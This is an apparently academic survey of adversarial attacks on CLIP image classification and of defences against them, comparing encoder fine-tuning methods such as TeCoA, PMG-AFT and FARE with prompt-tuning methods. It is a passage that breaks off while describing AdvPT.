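# Robustness of prompt-tuned and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders

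## How CLIP classifies images and which parts a defence can train

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. It can sort photographs into almost any set of categories, given only their names. But someone with a copy of the model can make it pick the wrong category nearly every time by changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers have tried two main remedies. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE retrain the part of CLIP that processes images on attacked images. APT, FAP and their relatives leave that part unchanged and train a small set of extra inputs, called prompts. Both groups use the same classifier, kind of attack and basic training recipe, but they differ in which parameters they train.

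### Classification by matching

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, the image embedding, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, without using a fixed list of categories. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to make the vectors of true pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

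Turning CLIP into a classifier takes little extra work. To sort images into $K$ classes, one writes a short text $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder converts each text into a class vector. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image embedding.

Write $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder, and rescale both outputs to length one:

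$$z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\psi(t_k)}{\|\psi(t_k)\|_2}.$$

The score of class $k$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the prediction is the class with the highest score:

$$s_k(x) = \langle z(x), w_k\rangle, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} s_k(x).$$

Training also requires probabilities, which CLIP computes with a softmax, $p_k(x) = e^{s_k(x)/\tau} / \sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ changes the model's apparent confidence but never which class is most probable. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, small differences in angle have a large effect on the probabilities. For example, scores of 0.27 and 0.24 give odds of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1.

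As Radford and colleagues point out, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The boundary between classes $j$ and $k$ is the flat surface where $\langle z, w_j - w_k\rangle = 0$. The two ways to change a prediction are therefore to move $z(x)$ and to move the class vectors, which shifts the boundary.

Even hand-written changes to the text, with both encoders left unchanged, move the boundary enough to affect accuracy. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird, and the bare word "crane" could mean either. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the class vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points.

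### The attack

The usual attack on CLIP adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, under the limit that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels per colour, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one level. The attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image at once. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention could notice changes of 4/255. The attack succeeds if $\hat{y}(x+\delta) \ne y$, where $y$ is the correct label.

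The standard assumption is that the attacker knows everything, including the encoders' weights and the texts behind the class vectors (a "white-box" attack). Knowing the texts can strengthen the attack. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of six prompts for classifying and six for attacking. For five of the six classifying prompts, the strongest attack used the same prompt as the classifier, and for the sixth, using the same prompt came within 0.06 points of the strongest attack. Attacking with a different prompt could overstate accuracy by more than 3 points, a sizeable error when the true figures were around 10%, so a test of a learned prompt has to use that same prompt in the attack.

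The workhorse for finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes as follows:

1. Start from the image plus random noise within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the result through CLIP and compute the loss $L = -\log p_y$, which is small when the model is confident of the correct class.
3. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel value. Its sign gives the direction in which a small change to that value would increase the loss.
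4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, whatever the size of the gradient.
5. Pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and any value outside $[0,1]$ back into range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

In one line, with $\Pi$ standing for the clipping in step 5:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, y)\right).$$

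Only the sign matters in step 4 because the limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another. Li and colleagues tested their models with 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, each step changes a value by one brightness level, so four steps in the same direction reach the limit.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD.

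But PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed one way this happens. When a model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published defence, they divided the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, and PGD began to work.

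AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third gradient-based attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, accuracy under AutoAttack was in all but two cases lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

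Such tests measure clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated $\varepsilon$. Images that the model gets wrong without any attack count as failures in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so the measured value is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that $\varepsilon$.

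For CLIP as OpenAI released it, the upper bound is already about zero. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions, on 13 datasets besides ImageNet. Clean accuracy averaged 73.1%, and robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ averaged 0.0%. On STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0%. On PCAM, which asks whether a tissue image contains a tumour, it fell from 52.0%, about chance, to 0.0%.

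These robust figures come from 1,000 images per dataset and only the first two attacks in AutoAttack (just the first for PCAM). Because the results were already at zero, a fuller test could not have lowered them. The smaller ViT-B/32 does no better. Its average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 0.3% at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, a change of one brightness level.

### Adversarial training

The main defence against such attacks is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

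$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer part is the training, which searches for values of $\theta$, the trainable numbers, that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, then updates $\theta$ as usual using the attacked images. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the model has changed. Each PGD step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack makes training take about eleven times as many passes.

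If the inner part could be solved exactly, a low enough loss on an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of it succeeds. PGD only approximates the solution, so it gives no such guarantee, and the trained model must still be tested against strong attacks.

### What can be trained

The formula doesn't specify $\theta$, which could be every weight in CLIP or a few parameters outside it. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) tried training either the model's weights or a visual prompt in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, the paper that introduced TeCoA. Later work has added other options.

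The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP is convenient for comparing sizes. Its image encoder is a "base"-size Vision Transformer that cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A 224-pixel image gives 49 squares. The encoder turns each square into a token, a vector of 768 numbers, and passes the tokens through 12 layers. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2023) reports that the whole model has 151 million parameters and produces embeddings of 512 numbers. About 88 million of the parameters belong to the image encoder.

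The counts below follow from those dimensions. The choice of 16 vectors or tokens, and of a 30-pixel frame, is only for illustration.

| Trainable part | What it changes | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt: 16 learned vectors placed beside the class name | The class vectors $w_k$ | 8,192 |
| Visual tokens at the input: 16 learned tokens beside the image's own 49 | The computation inside $\phi$, from the first layer on | 12,288 |
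| Pixel prompt: a learned frame 30 pixels wide, added to every image | The image before it enters $\phi$ | 69,840 |
| Visual tokens in many layers: 16 new ones in each of the 12 | The computation inside $\phi$, at every layer | 147,456 |
| Linear head for 1,000 classes | Replaces the class vectors | 513,000 |
| Whole image encoder | $\phi$ itself | about 88 million |

The order of sizes is not fixed. A text prompt can be as short as one learned vector, which is 512 numbers, but Li and colleagues tested a variant with separate vectors for every class, which comes to 8.2 million numbers with 16 vectors for each of 1,000 classes. A pixel prompt that covers the whole image has 150,528 values, slightly more than the tokens in all 12 layers, while a linear head for ten classes needs only 5,130. The image encoder is the largest part in every case, at about 10,000 times the size of the 16-vector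 text prompt.

A prompt may have too few trainable parameters to make CLIP robust. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images, because it has to learn a more complicated boundary. However, they trained all of their networks' weights from scratch. The finding doesn't apply directly to a prompt, which also relies on CLIP's 151 million parameters, even though these stay fixed during training.

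### Which test images

Robust accuracy also depends on how the test data relate to the data used to train the defence. In in-distribution testing, both come from the same dataset, so a defence trained on the training images of a flower dataset, for example, is tested on other images from that dataset. Li and colleagues tested this way on 11 datasets, training on 1, 4 or 16 images per class or on the full training set (for ImageNet, 100 images per class).

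Zero-shot transfer means performance on datasets or classes that the defence was not trained on. Typically, the defence is trained on ImageNet and tested on datasets of other images, such as flowers, cars or satellite photographs, with new class vectors made from the new class names. A linear head cannot be used for new classes because it has weights only for the classes in its training data. A text prompt with separate vectors for each class has the same limitation.

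Papers differ on which datasets they count as zero-shot. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain renditions and drawings of ImageNet classes. Schlarmann and colleagues include both in their zero-shot average, while Li and colleagues report them separately, as a change in the images but not in the classes. Two zero-shot averages may therefore differ partly because they cover different datasets.

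## Retraining the image encoder on attacked images: TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all retrain CLIP's image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged, so it can still turn new class names into class vectors after training. All three alternate between attacking a batch of images with PGD and updating the weights on the attacked images. They differ in the target that the embedding of an attacked image has to match. TeCoA uses the class vector of the correct label. PMG-AFT keeps that target and adds two sets of class probabilities as further targets. FARE doesn't use labels, and its target is the embedding that CLIP's original image encoder (the standard encoder) gives the image before the attack.

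### TeCoA

TeCoA (2023) is short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. The usual way to train a robust classifier is to put a new linear head on the image encoder and train on numbered labels. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for CLIP, this destroys zero-shot ability because the loss no longer connects the image encoder to the text encoder. TeCoA keeps the connection by using the class vectors as the head.

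Training needs labelled images, usually ImageNet. The text encoder computes the class vectors $w_k$ once, before training starts, and they never change. The rest is Mądry and colleagues' nested problem, with CLIP's own zero-shot classifier as the model and the image encoder's weights as $\theta$:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i + \delta).$$

Here $p_{y_i}$ is again the probability of the correct class. The loss, called cross-entropy, falls when an attacked image's embedding turns towards the correct class vector and away from the others. The clean image is used only as the starting point for the attack.

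Results depend a good deal on the training schedule. The original TeCoA encoder, a ViT-B/32, was trained for ten passes over ImageNet with two PGD steps per image at $\varepsilon = 1/255$. Schlarmann and colleagues trained another with two passes, ten PGD steps and their own optimiser settings. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 70.3% and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 35.8% to 53.2%, but average robust accuracy on other datasets stayed at 38.2%. Comparisons with TeCoA in different papers may therefore involve quite different encoders.

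Schlarmann and colleagues have two objections to TeCoA's loss itself. One is that it uses only the training classes, so fine-tuning can distort an image's position relative to other texts. They say this is why TeCoA loses so much clean accuracy on other datasets.

The class probabilities depend on the embedding only through differences between scores, $\langle z, w_j - w_k\rangle$. With $K$ classes, the vectors $w_j - w_k$ span at most $K-1$ directions. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet that some of these papers train on, has 200 classes, so they span at most 199 of the 512 dimensions of a ViT-B/32 embedding. Two unit-length embeddings that differ only in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 313, have the same loss. But the text vector for an unseen class, such as a species of orchid, can lie partly in those dimensions and so give the two embeddings different scores.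 ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span all 512 dimensions, which leaves no direction without any effect on the loss, but some directions still affect it far more than others.

The other objection is that TeCoA's loss does not constrain the embedding's length. The loss uses cosines, so multiplying each $\phi(x)$ by any positive number, even a different one for each image, does not change it. Training can therefore stretch or shrink the embeddings arbitrarily. This does not affect zero-shot classification, which also uses cosines, but it can harm larger models that take CLIP's output without rescaling it. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that retraining the part that connects such a model to CLIP could fix this, but they see no easy fix for the dependence on the training classes.

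### PMG-AFT

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), treat TeCoA's drop in performance on other datasets as overfitting. They found that adversarial fine-tuning on TinyImageNet moved the weights further from those of the original CLIP than fine-tuning on clean images did. Their method, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), restricts the model's outputs rather than restricting its weights directly, as earlier remedies for overfitting do.

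The inputs are the same as TeCoA's, and so is the attack: PGD increases the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$ and nothing else. The difference comes in the weight update, which needs three sets of class probabilities, all computed with the same class vectors. Write $x'$ for the attacked image:

- $p(x')$, from the encoder in training, on the attacked image
- $p^{0}(x')$, from the frozen standard encoder, also on the attacked image
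- $p(x)$, from the encoder in training, on the clean image

The loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x') + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x') \,\|\, p^{0}(x')\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x') \,\|\, p(x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and large when a class has substantial probability under $p$ but almost none under $q$. The term with weight $\alpha$ keeps the new encoder close to the old one. The term with weight $\beta$ makes the new encoder give similar answers with and without the attack, whatever the label. Wang and colleagues got the best results with both weights at 1.

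The standard encoder isn't robust to attacks, but its response to an attacked image may still be useful guidance because PGD targets the encoder being trained. At the first update the two encoders are identical, so the $\alpha$ term is zero. As they grow apart, a perturbation made for the encoder being trained may fool the standard encoder less completely. The standard encoder's probabilities can then still carry useful information, for instance that a picture of a husky resembles a wolf more than a teapot.

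Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 for ten passes over TinyImageNet, and tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. Both training and testing used ten-step PGD at $\varepsilon = 1/255$. Adding the terms one at a time gave these averages:

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only (TeCoA) | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| With the $\alpha$ term | 58.28 | 28.44 |
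| With the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms | 55.72 | 32.04 |

The $\alpha$ term raises clean accuracy by 11.29 points but robust accuracy by only 1.48. The $\beta$ term raises robust accuracy by 3.60 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.56. The comparison does not include the $\beta$ term alone, so it is unclear whether its robust accuracy gain would appear without guidance from the standard encoder.

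The PGD attack in these tests was fairly weak. It left the original CLIP with 17.38% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack at the same radius left it with 1.74%. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA fell from 26.96% to 10.33% and PMG-AFT from 31.95% to 17.91%, so PMG-AFT's lead grew from about 5 points to 7.6. The separate contributions of the two terms were measured only with PGD, and a difference as small as 1.48 points could easily change under a stronger attack.

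PMG-AFT's default settings were also chosen for a small training set. *AGFT* (2026), which compares several of these methods on ImageNet, warns that those settings may not be optimal there and retunes PMG-AFT's learning rate before the comparison.

### FARE

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) needs neither labels nor class names. Schlarmann and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an answer to both of their objections to TeCoA. It starts with two copies of CLIP's image encoder. One, $\phi_0$, stays frozen, and training changes the other, $\phi$. For each batch:

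1. The frozen copy computes the embedding of every clean image, $\phi_0(x)$.
2. PGD looks for the perturbation that moves $\phi(x+\delta)$ as far as possible from $\phi_0(x)$.
3. The weights of $\phi$ move so as to reduce that distance.

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

At the start the two copies are identical, so the distance for an unperturbed image is zero, its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so PGD has to begin from a randomly perturbed image to get a nonzero gradient.

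The loss doesn't rescale the embeddings to length one, so it penalises a change in length as much as an equally large change in any other direction. It also preserves clean behaviour without a separate term. The attacker can always choose a perturbation of zero, so the loss can never be smaller than the distance between the new and old embeddings of the clean image. Reducing the loss towards zero therefore makes the encoder robust and keeps its clean embeddings close to the original ones.

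Schlarmann and colleagues trained their main TeCoA and FARE encoders, all ViT-L/14, for two passes over ImageNet. The attacks used ten PGD steps of size 1/255, with $\varepsilon$ at either 2/255 or 4/255. They computed FARE's loss only on the output for the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. Including the outputs for all the image patches took more memory and computation without improving the results.

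On the smaller ViT-B/32, replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed the average accuracies by at most half a percentage point. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update, mattered more, even with a loss built to preserve the old embeddings. Raising it tenfold increased ImageNet robust accuracy at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate.

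The table gives the average squared distance between each method's embedding of an attacked image and the standard encoder's embedding of the clean image. The average is over 500 ImageNet images, with an attack at 4/255 that maximises this distance.

| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
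| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are already far from the original ones before any attack, and the attack adds comparatively little to that distance. TeCoA has made the encoder stable but changed its embeddings substantially, whereas FARE keeps them much closer to the originals. Squared distance includes changes in both direction and length, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes to TeCoA's shift.

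### What FARE's theorem guarantees

FARE's loss doesn't involve text, yet classification depends on the angle between an image embedding and a text vector. Schlarmann and colleagues link the two in their Theorem 3.1. For any image $x$ and any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_0(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2.$$

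If fine-tuning moves an embedding only a short distance relative to its length, the embedding's score with every possible text stays almost the same. This includes texts for classes that don't appear in the training data, and TeCoA's loss does not ensure this for those classes.

The text vector has length one after rescaling, so the score cannot change by more than the distance between the two rescaled image embeddings. Before rescaling, the embeddings differ by $\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\|_2$, and their lengths differ by at most the same amount. Dividing both differences by $\|\phi_0(x)\|_2$ and adding them gives a bound on the distance, with the factor of 2. Swapping the roles of the two embeddings gives the same bound with $\|\phi(x)\|_2$ in the denominator, and the theorem's bound is the smaller of the two.

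Suppose, for illustration, that both embeddings have length 20. As in the earlier example, the standard encoder gives the top class a score of 0.27 and the runner-up 0.24. If fine-tuning moves the embedding by 0.1, each score can change by at most $2 \times 0.1 / 20 = 0.01$. The top class then scores at least 0.26 and the runner-up at most 0.25, so the prediction stays the same. If the embedding moves by 0.2, scores can change by up to 0.02, so the top class could fall to 0.25 and the runner-up could rise to 0.26. The bound guarantees the same prediction only if the embedding moves by less than 0.15.

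The real distances are much larger. For FARE trained at 4/255, the average squared distance on clean images is 47.6, the square root of which is about 6.9. With embeddings of length 20, the theorem's bound on the change in a score is then 0.69, which is loose enough to permit almost any prediction. Guaranteeing a lead of 0.03 at that distance would require embeddings of length about 920.

So the theorem gives a good reason to reduce FARE's loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoders Schlarmann and colleagues trained preserve CLIP's predictions. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole shift points along the text vector, and this is unusual. ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a shift in a random direction would have a component of only about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6%, along any given vector. In the example above, a typical score would then change by about 0.012 instead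 of 0.69. Shifts from fine-tuning are not random, so whether FARE preserves CLIP's predictions has to be tested by measuring its accuracy.

The same proof works with $\phi(x+\delta)$ in place of $\phi(x)$, so a small enough FARE loss would also keep an attacked image's scores close to the standard encoder's scores for the clean image.

### Why matching features works in FARE but not in PMG-AFT

Wang and colleagues also tried comparing embeddings, as FARE does, in place of class probabilities. It worked badly. Their comparison covers two places to measure the gap between the new and the standard encoder ("output" means the class probabilities and "features" the layer before them) and three ways to measure it:

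| What PMG-AFT matches | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, KL divergence | 55.71 | 31.95 |
| Output, L2 distance | 48.21 | 27.23 |
| Features, L2 distance | 38.32 | 22.90 |
| Features, cosine distance | 52.98 | 24.53 |

Matching features by L2 distance gave lower clean and robust accuracy than plain TeCoA, which scored 46.99% and 26.96% respectively in the same tests. FARE, however, relies entirely on matching features by squared L2 distance.

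The two methods have different targets, though. PMG-AFT compares the new encoder's response to the attacked image with the original encoder's response to the same attacked image, while FARE compares it with the original encoder's response to the clean image. For the original CLIP, before any retraining, PMG-AFT's feature term would be exactly zero under any attack, because each embedding would be compared with itself. The same encoder has an average FARE loss of 903.8. Reducing FARE's loss can thus produce robustness by itself. PMG-AFT's term can only keep the encoder close to the original while other terms make it robust, and if the term is too strong, the encoder will be less robust.

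This explains why feature matching plays such different roles in the two methods, but it may not explain the numbers in the table. All four rows, including the best one, use the attacked image as the target, so the target alone can't explain the differences between them. It also doesn't explain why clean accuracy fell to 38.32%. The original CLIP scored 59.98% in these tests, so a term that merely kept the encoder close to CLIP should have raised clean accuracy.

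One possible reason for the drop is the scale of the loss terms. Cross-entropy for random guessing among 200 classes is about 5.3, while distances between raw embeddings can be much larger. If Wang and colleagues kept the weight at 1 in every row, the L2 feature term may have outweighed the others. Switching to cosine distance, which ignores embedding length and can't exceed 2, recovered 14.66 points of clean accuracy but only 1.63 points of robust accuracy.

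Another reason could be which directions each term restricts. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared the two kinds of matching mathematically. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the new encoder's rescaled embedding and the target. Feature matching penalises $\|\Delta\|_2^2$, which treats every direction alike. For small differences, matching probabilities comes to approximately

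$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2} \sum_{j,k} p_j\, p_k\, \langle w_j - w_k, \Delta\rangle^2,$$

where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the target probabilities. A shift matters here only if it changes the difference between two training classes' scores, and then in proportion to the product of their probabilities. For two classes at 50% each, the product is 0.25. At 99% and 1% it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

Cui and colleagues did this analysis for a clean target, but the same algebra applies to an attacked one. The algebra suggests that PMG-AFT's feature term trains the new encoder to match the standard encoder's whole response to the attack. The output term trains it to match only the part of that response that affects the training classes, which leaves the cross-entropy loss freer to correct the rest.

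Later work provides indirect evidence that using the standard encoder's response to the attacked image as the target is not always harmful. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) also match features to this target, after rescaling them to length one. They report that matching features helps clean accuracy and matching probabilities helps robustness. Wang and colleagues' cosine row fits that pattern, with clean accuracy 6 points higher than TeCoA's and robust accuracy 2.4 points lower.

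Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, combined FARE's loss, which uses the clean target, with TeCoA's cross-entropy. On datasets outside the training data, average robust accuracy rose from 22.4% with FARE alone to 23.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.7%. So feature matching and labels can work together when the target is clean. But this experiment also differed from Wang and colleagues' in the attack, the training data, the radius and the encoder, a ViT-B/16, which uses smaller image patches than ViT-B/32.

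The difference in targets therefore probably explains part of PMG-AFT's poor results with features, but none of these papers isolates its effect. A direct test would repeat the experiment in the row with features and L2 distance, changing only the target from the attacked image to the clean one.

### How the objectives changed in 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods address the objection that TeCoA depends on a short list of class names. They still retrain the image encoder on images attacked during training, but they change the text that guides the attack, the training data, or what the new encoder has to preserve.

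QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), which Waseda and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces class names with captions. Before training, a captioning model writes about 50 words for each training image, roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder can take. Training reduces a loss that adds a weighted contrastive term to FARE's squared distance. The contrastive term is small when an attacked image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. PGD creates the attacked images by increasing the same combined loss.

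Waseda and colleagues chose this combination after measuring where each kind of attack moves an image's embedding. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the attacked image's embedding and three others, over 10,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Clean image | Class label | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA's | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE's | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
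| Caption only | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| QT-AFT's | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack mostly removes the image's similarity to its label and leaves much of its similarity to its caption. Training against this attack therefore does less to make the encoder resist changes to other features of the image, such as colours, materials and background. FARE's attack moves the image's embedding furthest from the original, but it uses no text to direct the change, and QT-AFT's attack moves the embedding further from the caption than FARE's does.

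SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning) keeps the class labels but describes each class in several ways. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked images of six kinds of animal using the usual text, "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Every attack lowered the image's similarity to that text. When they instead compared the attacked images with descriptions written by a language model, such as one likening a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, only 64.8% of the attacks lowered the similarity. With a third measure, which compares parts of the image with such descriptions, the figure was 28.6%. Many of the attacks therefore worked mainly against the particular wording used to make them.

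In SAFT, a language model, which may also take images as input, writes a set of descriptions for each class. CLIP's text encoder ranks them by similarity to the class name, and SAFT keeps the top five. This is meant to drop invented details, but a plausible mistake could get through because the ranking measures similarity to the name, not accuracy. PGD then perturbs the image to lower its average similarity to the descriptions, and training adjusts the image encoder to raise it. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues combine this with the loss of an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, which also preserves the parts of the image that the original CLIP associates with the text.

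AdvFLYP (adversarially fine-tune like you pretrain) changes both the training data and the loss. Xing and colleagues argue that labels suit CLIP poorly, because its original training paired each image with its own text, while a labelled dataset gives hundreds of different dog pictures the same text. They collected a million image-text pairs from the web and trained on them with CLIP's original contrastive loss, keeping the text encoder frozen. This loss compares every image in a batch with every text, so PGD has to perturb the whole batch together, whereas TeCoA's attack treats each image separately. Web texts are noisy and can distort the embeddings, so a fuller version adds the feature and probability terms mentioned above. Both terms compare the new encoder's output for an attacked image with its output for the clean image and with the standard encoder's output for the attacked image.

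AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) changes TeCoA's training targets. TeCoA's cross-entropy gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class 0, so for a picture of a husky, "wolf" is as wrong an answer as "teapot". According to Cui and colleagues, AGFT replaces these targets with the original CLIP's probabilities, after adjusting the temperature to control how evenly they are spread. The new encoder then learns to preserve how strongly CLIP connects an image with each candidate text, including the wrong ones. By their formula, though, these targets still constrain the image embedding only along the directions that separate the candidate texts.

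Their own method, TRAG (textual response-aware guidance), is meant to overcome that limit. Like FARE, it penalises any shift away from the standard encoder's embedding of the clean image, but it weights each direction differently. To find the weights, Cui and colleagues take a set of known texts and calculate how each text's vector would respond to small changes in the word embeddings fed to the text encoder. If such changes move the vector a long way in some direction, that direction probably separates texts with different meanings, including texts outside the set. Shifting the image embedding in that direction would then be likely to change how the image matches those texts.

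Cui and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total weight, the average worst-case error is smallest when each direction's weight is proportional to the size of its response. Suppose two directions have responses of 4 and 1 and share a total weight of 5. Each direction adds its squared response divided by its weight to the error. Equal weights of 2.5 give an error of $16/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 6.8$, while weights of 4 and 1 give $16/4 + 1/1 = 5$.

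TRAG calculates the weights for each text once, before training. For each training image, it combines these weights, giving more influence to texts that the original CLIP scores as more relevant to the clean image. It adds the resulting penalty to the ordinary loss on attacked images, so the encoder can be free to change in different directions for a picture of a flower than for a picture of a car.

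## Training prompts around a frozen encoder

Prompt methods train only a prompt and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. A text prompt changes the class vectors, a visual prompt changes the image embedding, and a joint prompt changes both.

Because the encoder is frozen, its robustness, or lack of it, carries over into the results. Some researchers train prompts around the standard encoder and others around a robust encoder already trained with TeCoA, so robust accuracies from different papers are often not comparable.

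| Method | Learned input | Frozen image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPT | 32 text vectors | Standard |
| APT | 1 to 16 text vectors, shared or separate for each class | Robust (TeCoA) |
| Adversarial visual prompting, as tested alongside APT | Pixels | Robust (TeCoA) |
| Prompt version of TeCoA | Pixels and visual tokens | Standard |
| FAP | 2 visual and 2 text tokens in each of nine layers | Standard |
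| ER-APT | The same as FAP | Standard |
| CAPT | 16 visual and 16 text tokens in each of nine layers | Robust (TeCoA) |

### Text prompts

CLIP's text encoder begins by turning each word into a vector. A text prompt replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with $M$ learned ones, called context vectors, and keeps those for the class name, $c_k$:

$$t_k = [v_1, \dots, v_M, c_k].$$

The context vectors don't have to match any real words, so gradient descent can adjust them freely.

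Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, introduced AdvPT, which runs the attack only once:

1. PGD perturbs every training image to move its embedding away from the clean embedding. It takes ten steps, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.
2. The image encoder computes the embeddings of the attacked images, and AdvPT stores them.
3. Training adjusts the context vectors to reduce the cross-entropy on the stored embeddings. This step needs only the text encoder.

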